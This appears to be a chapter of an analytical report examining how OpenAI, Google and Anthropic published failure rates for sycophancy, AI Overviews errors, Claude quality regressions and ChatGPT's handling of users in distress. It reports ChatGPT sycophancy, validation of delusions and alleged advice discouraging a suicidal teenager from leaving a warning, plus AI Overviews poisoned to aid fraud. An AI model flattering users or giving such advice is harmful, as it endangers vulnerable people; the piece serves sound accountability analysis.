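By August, however, OpenAI had a way to measure sycophancy in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its next major model, reports that in a random sample of real replies, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the GPT-4o rate, so readers can't tell how much sycophancy remained. The card does give absolute scores for an offline test, 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, but that test used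 messages that could elicit a bad reply, so the scores don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. The card also compares GPT-5 with that summer's GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn. Applying the same method to replies from the last weekend of April would have given the failure rate missing from both posts.

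## Google's AI Overviews: fewer than one violation in 7 million queries

Unlike OpenAI, Google published a failure rate after its product made embarrassing errors. In May 2024 it released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are summaries that a language model writes from web pages, and they appear above the ordinary search results. Users soon shared absurd ones. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, quotes one that recommended adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* confirms that overviews told people to eat one to three rocks a day, an idea from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. A *New York Times* report, copied in the AI Incident Database (2024), adds that overviews called Barack Obama the first Muslim president and said that Andrew Jackson, who died in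 1845, graduated from college in 2005.

A Google spokesperson said that the examples came from "generally very uncommon queries". Meanwhile, according to The Verge (2024), Google was racing to disable overviews by hand for particular searches. On 30 May it published a fuller explanation, *AI Overviews*, by Liz Reid, its head of search. Near the end of the post, Google put the rate of content policy violations at "less than one in every 7 million unique queries". Other outlets repeated this figure, which counted only queries that produced an overview.

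### What the figure counted

Google counted content policy violations, which it described as information that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". An answer can be wrong without being any of these. The claim that Jackson graduated in 2005 is false but harmless, so it probably would not count. The glue recipe might, but Google did not say whether it did. uSERP, a marketing firm, missed this distinction in its article *Google Explains Improvements To its AI Overviews*, which said that inaccurate answers had affected fewer than one in 7 million queries.

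Google also did not say how it had looked for violations. Just before giving the figure, it mentioned "monitoring feedback and external reports", which suggests that it learned of at least some violations from complaints. If it counted only those, the figure depends heavily on the share of violations that people reported. Users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 flagged at most about 5% of its inappropriate replies. At that rate, one reported violation in 7 million queries would imply one actual violation in 350,000. Search users may report violations more or less often than BlenderBot's users did, so this calculation only illustrates how much unreported violations could change the rate.

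The denominator is unique queries. Google did not define the term, but it normally means that a query counts once however many people type it, in which case the rate doesn't show how many people saw a violation. Suppose people make 70 million searches using 7 million different queries, and one of those queries produces a harmful overview. That overview appears in one search in 70 million if one person types the query, and in one in 700 if 100,000 people do, but Google's rate is one in 7 million either way. Google may also write a new overview each time someone repeats a query, so a query that passed when Google checked it could fail later. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, notes that the same query can produce a right answer and a wrong one seconds apart.

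Google could have chosen a denominator that gave a lower rate. It counted distinct queries, and if the bad overviews came from rare queries, as the company argued, a rate per search would have been lower. Google also left out searches that produced no overview, which would have lowered the rate even though they could not have produced a bad overview.

At a rate of fewer than one violation in 7 million, a billion unique queries could include up to about 143 violations. A billion is not a large number for Google, which had served more than a billion queries with overviews in testing before the launch. Google did not give the number of violations, the number of queries or the period they covered. The rate also doesn't measure ordinary errors, so it would be the same whether a billion queries produced 143 wrong answers or 100 million.

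### The post's other claims

Like Microsoft after Bing's first week, Google began with good news from users, writing that people were more satisfied with their search results when they had overviews. It gave no figure. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a later randomised experiment that contradicts this. Overviews did not increase users' reported satisfaction, and they reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

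The post's only claim about the accuracy rate was that overviews were "on par" in Google's tests with featured snippets, an older feature that shows an extract from a web page at the top of the results. Google didn't give the rate for either feature, so both could have been right 99% of the time or 80%.

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues came closest to testing this claim independently. They ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025, and 322 of the result pages had both an overview and a snippet. Human coders found the two inconsistent on 32% of those pages. Some differed in conditions or emphasis, but on about 20% of the 322 pages the answers contradicted each other outright or gave conflicting numbers. If at least one answer was wrong each time, the error rates of the two features average at least 10% on these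 pages. This estimate is rough because two different figures for how long baby acne lasts, for example, might both be defensible. Still, it suggests that Google's claim could be true without being very reassuring.

Google was right that some of the worst screenshots were fake. In one, an overview appeared to suggest that a depressed person jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The *New York Times* briefly reported it as real and then issued a correction, according to a reader's note in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024). Quartz described the bridge answer as a real case even in its article about Google's post. Platformer accepted that many of the most viral images were fake but thought this was irrelevant, because once Google recommends eating rocks, almost any fake seems plausible. That explains why people believed the fakes, but anyone who used them to judge how dangerous overviews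 were would have been misled.

Google wrote of "a very large number" of fake screenshots but did not give a figure. It encouraged people who saw alarming screenshots to run the search themselves. Doing so could confirm that a screenshot was real but not that it was fake, because Google was removing overviews at the time and its answers vary anyway.

The post is better on causes and fixes. Google explained that its system had taken satire and forum jokes seriously and had sometimes misread web pages. It had made more than a dozen technical changes, such as detecting nonsensical queries better, using less satire and user-generated content, and not showing overviews for kinds of query where they weren't helping. Outside data suggest that it did become more cautious. TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?* reports figures from BrightEdge, a marketing company, in which the share of queries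 with an overview fell from 11% to 7% during June. (Google had disputed earlier BrightEdge figures, saying that the company's queries were not representative.)

Hu and colleagues also found signs that Google's filters catch some bad overviews. The code of the result pages contained 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of these had little relevance to the query, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and many contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material.

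### Whether rare queries excuse bad answers

Google's main defence was that hardly anyone asks the questions that produced bad answers. It wrote that before the screenshots spread, "practically no one asked" Google how many rocks to eat. There was also little serious writing on the subject, a gap known as a data void. The overview relied on a copy of the *Onion* article that a geology software company had republished on its website.

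This is a fair point about risk, since someone who asks how many rocks to eat is probably joking, and viral screenshots are a cherry-picked sample. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison (2024) writes that he had heard AI companies call such bugs "screenshot attacks" because the biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot.

However, some of the failing queries were ordinary. Platformer pointed out that people might well ask how to get cheese to stick to pizza or what religion US presidents had, and that Google had handled such questions well before it added AI. The error about Obama did not come from a data void either. Domus' *How’s Google’s AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) traces it to an accurate academic work that debunked the claim, under the title *Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?*

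A rare query can also become common once its answer is famous. Roytburg writes that in June The Verge found that an overview still gave the glue advice to anyone who asked how much glue to put on pizza. This time it cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Fortune's reporters tried similar searches and got no overview, so Google may have fixed the problem by then.

A deeper problem with the defence is that individually rare queries can add up to a large number. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 3.4% of the two-word queries but 58% of those with six or more words. Two people are much less likely to type the same long query than the same short one, so overviews appear most often on rare queries. If a million people each ask a different odd question, we can't tell from the rarity of each question how many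 of them get a bad answer.

Google was still using the defence in 2026. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, had published a blog post claiming that he had won a hot-dog-eating championship, which he had made up. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. A Google spokesperson told the *Times* that most such examples were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do".

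Later that year, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reported that an Oregon man and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. The FBI says he used manipulated overviews to convince them that he was a professional American football player. Probably very few people besides his targets had reason to look him up, so the queries would have been extremely rare, but the overviews still mattered a great deal to those women. Courts also deal with particular answers rather than averages. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

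The Decoder pointed out in 2024 that with billions of searches a day, Google could dismiss any criticism as a few outliers. Critics therefore needed to test a set of queries rather than collect examples of failures.

### Accuracy tests in 2026

The *New York Times* commissioned such a test from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, including ones that check other models' claims. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. It searched Google for each question and had an AI model judge whether the overview gave the right answer. The Star reports 4,326 searches in each of two rounds. Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model, Gemini 3.

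Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, breaks down the later results for a smaller set of 1,609 queries, those for which Oumi had retrieved both the overview and the passages it cited. About 91% of these overviews had the right answer, but only 39% had the right answer and support for every claim they made. The 50% in Oumi's title therefore mostly reflects unsupported claims in overviews that answered the question correctly. A reader who saw only the title could easily conclude that half of all overviews are wrong, which is the opposite of uSERP's mistake.

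Google replied that the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions are unlike real searches. The first objection probably makes little difference, since Webb notes that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about three percentage points of each other. The second is stronger, because everyday searches might well produce fewer errors than difficult trivia, though they do produce some. The *Times* report describes a man in Toronto who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google answered in an overview that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. Google had written in 2024 that it aimed not to show overviews for hard news.

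The *Times* report also estimated, from more than 5 trillion Google searches a year, that overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. This is probably too high. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million, so the estimate seems to assume that every search produces an overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery got one for only 13.7% of their queries, which would reduce the number to about 7 million wrong answers an hour. That is still a rough guess, because neither trending queries nor SimpleQA questions represent all searches.

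Google's second objection applies less to the study by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, because it used trending queries, which people really search for. They divided 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages the overview cited. They found that 11% of claims lacked proper support, and in about a quarter of those cases a cited page contradicted the claim. They could not check social media and video pages, so the true share without support might be as low as 5.3%. The study measured faithfulness to sources, and an unsupported claim may still be true. But the results bear on Google's statement in 2024 that overviews show only information "backed up by top web results".

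The support rate in their results also depends heavily on whether claims or overviews are counted. While 89% of claims were supported, only 42% of overviews had every claim supported, because an overview contains 13 claims on average and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it.

All of this is consistent with Google's figure of fewer than one violation in 7 million queries. Suppose overviews appear for 100 million unique queries and are 91% accurate. Then 9 million would be wrong, while Google's rate would allow at most 14 policy violations. Both figures can be true if nearly all the wrong answers are errors that break no policy, like one Oumi found that gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum.

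### Health answers

Wrong answers about health are more likely to cause harm. In its 2024 post, Google wrote that it already had "strong guardrails" for health and had just tightened the rules on when overviews appear. But *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), a study of searches in 243 countries, found that Google's AI answered 1% of queries about Covid in 2024 and more than 66% in 2025.

In January 2026 the *Guardian* published an investigation into health overviews. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* describes its findings. One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, which is the opposite of the usual medical advice and could make them worse. Others listed normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that these vary with age, sex and other factors, so someone who was ill might think their results were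 fine. The liver test overviews may have contained no false statements, so they could have passed even an accuracy test.

Google responded to the *Guardian*'s investigation by saying that the vast majority of its AI Overviews are accurate. Its clinicians reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". Google did not say how many instances, or what was wrong with the rest. It also dismissed many examples as "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal. The *Guardian* collected examples instead of drawing a sample, so its investigation doesn't show how common inaccurate overviews are.

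The newspaper later noticed that overviews no longer appeared for some of the liver queries it had reported. But its reporters still got one at first when they typed "LFT reference range", using the abbreviation for liver function test. In 2024 Google had written that it does not simply fix queries one by one, yet these removals looked much like one-by-one fixes.

In July, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, published a larger test. The group ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts and rated Google's AI search features an "Unacceptable Risk", partly because they mishandled queries about mental health crises (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*). Google disputed the group's report. The rating combines many kinds of problem, from doing children's homework to giving instructions for deepfakes,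 so it can't be compared with a failure rate.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, did measure rates. In September 2026 they searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote separate grading criteria for each question. An AI model then graded the overviews against these criteria. Where the criteria included a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of overviews passed. But for 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these overviews, 22.2% made at least one such claim. So did 28% of the overviews that had passed the general check. A general check for errors evidently misses many that a physician would know to look for.

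The 22.2% figure is too high for health searches as a whole because it covers only questions where a physician had foreseen a particular mistake. The questions were also longer than most searches, though the main findings held when the researchers looked only at short ones. Overviews did better in emergencies, advising people to seek care with appropriate urgency in all but about 21 of 413 cases (94.9%).

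About 458 of the 2,065 overviews made a claim that physicians had warned against. If only one of them had broken Google's policy on potentially harmful information, the violation rate in this sample would have been more than 3,000 times the upper bound Google gave in 2024. The questions were unusually difficult, and Google has not said that its 2024 figure still holds, but difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Either Google's policy defines harm much more narrowly than these physicians did, or its monitoring misses most of the harmful answers.

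## Anthropic's Claude quality reports: one fault, several percentages

Google published a single failure rate for AI Overviews, whereas in September 2025 Anthropic published five rates for one fault in Claude. They ranged from under 0.0004% to about 30%, and readers used them to support opposite conclusions. Seven months later, Anthropic explained why the quality of its coding agent, Claude Code, had declined, but did not say what share of users or requests was affected.

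### Three bugs in August 2025

Some users complained in early August 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse. At first Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it began to investigate only late in the month. On 17 September it published *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

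The first was a routing bug. Anthropic had set up separate servers for requests of up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). From 5 August, some shorter requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more of these shorter requests to the wrong ones.

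The second bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally caused Claude to choose tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in reply to an English question. It affected the Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third bug came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and could make the system discard the most likely next token. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5, found user reports consistent with it for Opus 3, and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

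All five percentages concern the routing bug. Anthropic gave no rates for the other two bugs, so the share of users who encountered at least one of the three is unknown.

### Five answers to five questions

| Published figure | What Anthropic counted | Who would need it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Sonnet 4 requests that went astray at first | Someone who sent a single request in mid-August |
| 16% | Sonnet 4 requests that went astray in the worst hour, on 31 August | Someone checking work from that hour |
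| About 30% | Claude Code users with at least one misrouted message | A Claude Code user wondering whether the bug ever reached them |
| 0.18% | Sonnet 4 requests that went astray on Amazon's cloud, at the peak | A company that buys Claude through Amazon |
| Under 0.0004% | Requests that went astray on Google's cloud, 27 August to 16 September | A company that buys Claude through Google |

The highest reported percentage of affected requests is at least 40,000 times the lowest. Part of that gap is real, because the bug affected hardly any requests on Google's cloud, but part comes from comparing the worst hour with a three-week average. Anthropic did not publish an average for its own service over the whole month.

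The 30% figure covers Claude Code users who made requests "during this period", which could mean the whole month from 5 August or only the bad days after 29 August. The figure leaves out people who used Claude only through the chat app.

All five numerators count misrouted requests or the people who sent them, and Anthropic did not say how much worse the misrouting made the answers. The drop in quality may often have been too small to notice, since the company says Claude tends to recover well from isolated mistakes.

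A programmer who used Claude Code that August would want to know which of their sessions went to the wrong servers, so that they could recheck the code. Anthropic must have been able to connect misrouted messages to users, since it counted the affected users, but the post doesn't mention notifying them.

### How 0.8% of requests can become 30% of users

The expression behind the rule of three, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that none of a user's n requests goes astray, if each does so independently with probability p. So:

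share of users affected = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.8% and n = 45, the chance of hitting the bug at least once is 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or about 30%. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, two requests give a 29% chance. On Google's cloud, a user who made 45 requests had less than one chance in 5,000 of hitting the bug.

Forty-five requests is a small number for a coding agent, which usually sends another after each file it reads or command it runs. One heavy user's records from 2026 show about 34 such steps per session.

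However, Anthropic's routing was not independent. The company calls it "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, that user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. This makes the failures cluster. Imagine 1,000 users who each send 45 requests, of which 0.8%, or 360 in total, go astray:

| How the routing works | Users affected | Misrouted requests per affected user |
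|---|---|---|
| Every request is routed independently | 303 | 1.2 |
| Each session of 15 requests stays on one server | 24 | 15 |
| All 45 of a user's requests stay on one server | 8 | 45 |

The request rate is 0.8% in every row, but the users in the first row might ignore one odd answer, while the eight in the last row would find Claude worse all day and have good reason to complain. Reporting the share of users affected helps, but readers also need to know how many bad requests those users had. A report could give the share of users with more than ten, for example.

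Anthropic's own figures give some evidence of clustering. Anthropic says Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool in 2026. Someone who used it that much for a month would send at least several hundred requests. For 500 independent requests, each with a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the formula gives a 98% chance of meeting the bug at least once. If only 30% of users met it, the misrouted requests were probably concentrated among fewer people. This is far from proof, because people may have used the tool less in 2025, the average conceals many light users, and some users would have chosen models other than Sonnet 4.

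### Overblown or justified

Before the full report, *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, said on 9 September that the routing bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with more impact from 29 August. That may well be true of the month as a whole, but few readers would have guessed from it that about 30% of Claude Code users had received at least one degraded response.

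In the notice, Anthropic also said that the problem was resolved and had ended on 4 September. According to the later report, the company only started deploying the fix that day, and finished on its own service by 16 September and on Amazon's cloud by 18 September. Perhaps very few requests were still being misrouted after 4 September, but Anthropic gave no rate for those two weeks.

Developers who discussed the report online picked the figures that suited them. One who used Claude Code through Google's cloud quoted the 0.0004%, said it matched their own experience, and concluded that the bugs were much less common than the complaints had suggested. Another quoted the 30% and called it a huge bug. A third pointed out that 70% of users were unaffected, and argued that one bad message hardly mattered. Others objected that routing was sticky, so users counted as having "at least one" bad message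 might have had many. The third developer also wished that Anthropic had published the full distribution, which would have settled much of the argument.

The first developer's experience was good evidence about Google's cloud but almost no evidence about Anthropic's own service. The third developer's 70% depends on reading "at least one" as "exactly one", and nothing in the report supports that reading.

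The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* concluded that users had been right, and they were right that answers had become worse. Some had also suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude to save computing power. The company denied this, writing that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The bugs it described would explain the symptoms without any throttling.

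Commentators mostly welcomed the detail. Willison, in *Anthropic*, was "really glad" to see it, though he thought the company's reputation for reliability had suffered notably. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, also appreciated it but called it "the minimum level of transparency".

Anthropic admitted that its evaluations, which test a model's performance, had missed the decline, and that it had relied too much on noisy ones. Privacy rules also kept its engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. The company promised to use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the developer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent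 lack of unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code). Such a test might have caught the compiler bug, whereas a broad evaluation can easily miss an intermittent fault.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew in March 2026. On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The underlying models had not changed, and customers who connected their own software directly to Claude were unaffected.

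| Change | In effect | Result | Published measure of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude thought less before acting | "Slightly lower intelligence", no figure |
| Bug in clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices | None |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding | 3% on one evaluation |

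At least one of these was in effect on about 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April. The six weeks given in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) and the seven given in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) therefore both have a fair basis.

The only measured loss was 3%, from the change that lasted four days. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during its investigation, and one showed that drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company did not name the evaluation or say whether the drop was relative or in percentage points. InfoQ and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* both shortened the result to a 3% drop in quality. A hurried reader could conclude that Claude Code had been 3% worse all spring, although Anthropic published no figure for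 the two changes that lasted longest.

Even 3% could be easy to notice. If it meant three more failures in every 100 tasks, a user who gave Claude 23 tasks would have about a 50% chance of at least one extra failure. This calculation uses the same formula that converts request rates into user rates.

Outside firms reported larger percentages, but these are no easier to interpret. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality. That measure combined defects, security issues and completed tasks, and readers can't compare it with Anthropic's 3% without knowing the weight given to each component. The article also cites tests by Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This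 is weak evidence of a decline because the difference is tiny and the tests compared two models, not the same product before and after the changes.

### Why the tests missed it, and who was affected

Anthropic's tests detected the first change's effect, which was slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. The company considered this worthwhile at the time but now calls the decision "the wrong tradeoff".

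They did miss the bug in idle sessions. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, partly because the fault appeared only in sessions that had gone stale. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff, who needed more than a week to find the cause. (Anthropic later asked its models to review the same code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough context, and Opus 4.6 did not.)

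Anthropic had tested the instruction to write less for weeks without finding a problem, but its set of evaluations was too narrow. It now plans to run a broad set for every such change, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

The report doesn't give the share of users, sessions or requests affected by any of the three changes. Anthropic wrote only that each change had affected "a different slice of traffic". But it also wrote that most users kept the medium default even after the company made the setting more visible, so the first change probably affected more than half of the people using Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

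The idle-session bug was even more concentrated among certain users than the routing bug. A programmer who finished each session in one sitting would never have encountered it. But one user in a Hacker News discussion started by mfiguiere described often leaving sessions for hours or days before resuming them. Someone who worked that way could have encountered the bug in nearly every session for two weeks. If Anthropic had published the share of all requests affected, that figure would have hidden this difference.

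Anthropic could work out what share of users a change would affect. The Deep View reports an Anthropic engineer's estimate that new peak-hour limits would affect about 7% of users, and Nolan reports that a test of a pricing change reached about 2% of new sign-ups. Counting the sessions that users resumed after an hour should not have been much harder.

### Users who felt dismissed

The best-known complaint came from an analysis attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to InfoQ, it covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a command). The complaint, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), was that Claude had stopped reading widely before it edited code and become "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

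Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, posted a long reply on Hacker News as bcherny. He thanked Laurenzo for the care in the analysis but disputed its finding that Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. He said a recent change had hidden the reasoning from saved transcripts without reducing it, so someone analyzing transcripts could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He also defended medium effort as "a sweet spot" for most users, and said the product had shown them a message about it.

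Both of them seem to have been partly right. The 67% may be largely an artefact of what the transcripts recorded, and late February came before any of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed. Anthropic had also let Opus 4.6 decide how long to think from 9 February, which the April report doesn't discuss. But Claude Code had become worse by the time Cherny replied, and Anthropic soon abandoned the setting he defended. The message also didn't reach everyone. One user answered that they had learned of the new default only after the output "nosedived", and had lost perhaps a day's work.

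After the April report, some users told Anthropic that it had "gaslit" them. Nolan writes that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and had later presented some changes as benefiting them. Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency, telling Nolan that the issues had "specific technical causes that we documented in full in our postmortem". It also acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* asks whether a shortage of computing power was the real motive, since a Claude that thinks less is cheaper to run. That is plausible for the lower default, but nobody has produced direct evidence.

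The April report's statement that "We never intentionally degrade our models" probably did not help. The models were the same, but Anthropic had deliberately chosen a default that gave slightly less intelligent results in its own tests, and Claude Code users got worse answers. A careful reader would not be misled, because the report discloses that decision a few lines later.

### The two reports compared

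| | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From first fault to full report | 43 days | 50 days |
| Shares of requests or users | Five, all for one of three bugs | None |
| Measured loss of quality | None | 3%, for one of three changes |
| Compensation | None announced | Usage limits reset for all subscribers |

Anthropic took about equally long to publish the two reports, but users had firmer information sooner in 2025, when it confirmed two bugs on its status page eight days before the full account. Cherny replied publicly during the 2026 episode, so LeadDev's description of it as seven weeks of silence is too strong. In those replies, however, he defended the lower default and did not mention the idle-session bug.

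Readers can't estimate the total harm from either report, because they would need to know both how many people got worse answers and how much worse the answers were. The September report has figures only for the number of people affected, and the April report only for the drop in quality.

Anthropic had used the same form of compensation before. In November 2025, a fault counted some use of Sonnet as use of the Opus model, and Anthropic reset everyone's limits within 90 minutes of announcing the problem, according to its *Model usage attribution issues* (2025). A reset suits a fault that miscounts usage, and it partly suits the idle-session bug, which Anthropic believes also drained users' limits faster, but it compensates poorly for lost work. A subscriber who had nearly used up their allowance on 23 April gained almost a full one, even if Claude Code had worked well for them all spring,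 while someone who had cancelled after losing days to the bug got nothing.

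## OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT users in mental distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress each week, and by what percentage ChatGPT's answers to them had improved. But it did not publish how often ChatGPT still answered them badly, so readers could not work out the total harm, as with Anthropic's figures.

By then, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, had sued OpenAI over his suicide, which followed conversations with ChatGPT about killing himself. In *Moral hazard*, a *New York Times* opinion article reprinted by DT Next, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler writes that a teenager whose family was suing had wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would stop him, and that ChatGPT advised him against leaving one. Adler also describes a 35-year-old man who killed himself after OpenAI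 shut down a ChatGPT persona he loved. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, the Raines' amended complaint alleges that OpenAI shortened its safety testing and instructed the model not to leave conversations about self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* cites a later *New York Times* count of nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

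### What OpenAI counted

On 27 October the company published OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post about a recent update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. It included estimates for three kinds of distress:

| Signs OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
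| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI published only the percentages. The numbers of people follow from the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman had announced earlier that month.

In the row on suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The two percentages in the row on psychosis and mania are more comparable, and the share of messages is one-seventh of the share of users. If the average user sent 21 messages a week, users with signs of psychosis or mania would have sent an average of about three messages showing them, but a few of these users could have sent hundreds. Wired's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) notes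 that many people who say ChatGPT reinforced their delusions describe talking to it for hours at a time.

OpenAI was open about how hard these cases are to detect. It explained in a footnote that because such conversations are so rare, it had to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of them. It also warned that its estimates could change materially and that some users fall into more than one category. It deserves credit for this, since Microsoft and Google had explained much less about how they got their figures.

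OpenAI did not publish its detector's precision or recall, or say whether it had corrected the percentages for them. If 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, the actual number of people would be 140,000 instead of 560,000 at a precision of 20% and a recall of 80%, and about 1.1 million at a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. Wired reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed precisely how it identifies people in distress, beyond saying that it can take their chat history into account.

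The total number of people depends on how much the three groups overlap. It would be nearly 3 million if nobody belonged to more than one group, and 1.2 million if the groups overlapped as much as possible.

### Rare, or more than a million people

OpenAI called conversations that involve psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare". In Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies young adults' use of technology, replied that 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users can still be quite a few people. Platformer called the totals "disturbingly large".

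OpenAI used the phrase mainly to explain why measurement is difficult, which is fair because false alarms are a bigger problem when the thing being measured is rare. The total number of people affected is more useful for deciding how much effort to put into ChatGPT's answers, but the post gives no number of people. The wording is also strong by medical standards. European medicine leaflets call a side effect "very rare" if it affects fewer than one patient in 10,000, and "uncommon" if it affects between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Suicidal planning, at 15 users in 10,000, would count as "uncommon".

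The percentages also cover only a single week. If a new random 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning each week, about 7.5% would do so at least once in a year. If the same people showed them every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.15%. The actual yearly figure must lie between these extremes, but OpenAI published nothing that would narrow the range.

### How often ChatGPT answered badly

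These percentages measure how many users show signs of distress, not how often ChatGPT responds badly to them. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan to kill themselves is counted even if they get a careful reply and call a crisis line. A bad answer would be most dangerous for the 1.2 million people, but the post doesn't show how many of them got one.

OpenAI gave only relative reductions for real conversations. It estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 60% to 21% or from 10% to 3.5%. If 1.2 million people each received one answer a week, 252,000 answers a week would still fall short in the first case and 42,000 in the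 second.

To calculate a relative reduction, OpenAI must have estimated how common bad answers were before and after the update. It may have trusted the comparison more than the two rates. If an automatic grader misses half of all bad answers both before and after an update, both estimated rates will be half the true rates, but the relative reduction will be correct. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute values for this reason. But OpenAI published uncertain estimates of how many users were in distress, with caveats, and it could have done the same for bad answers.

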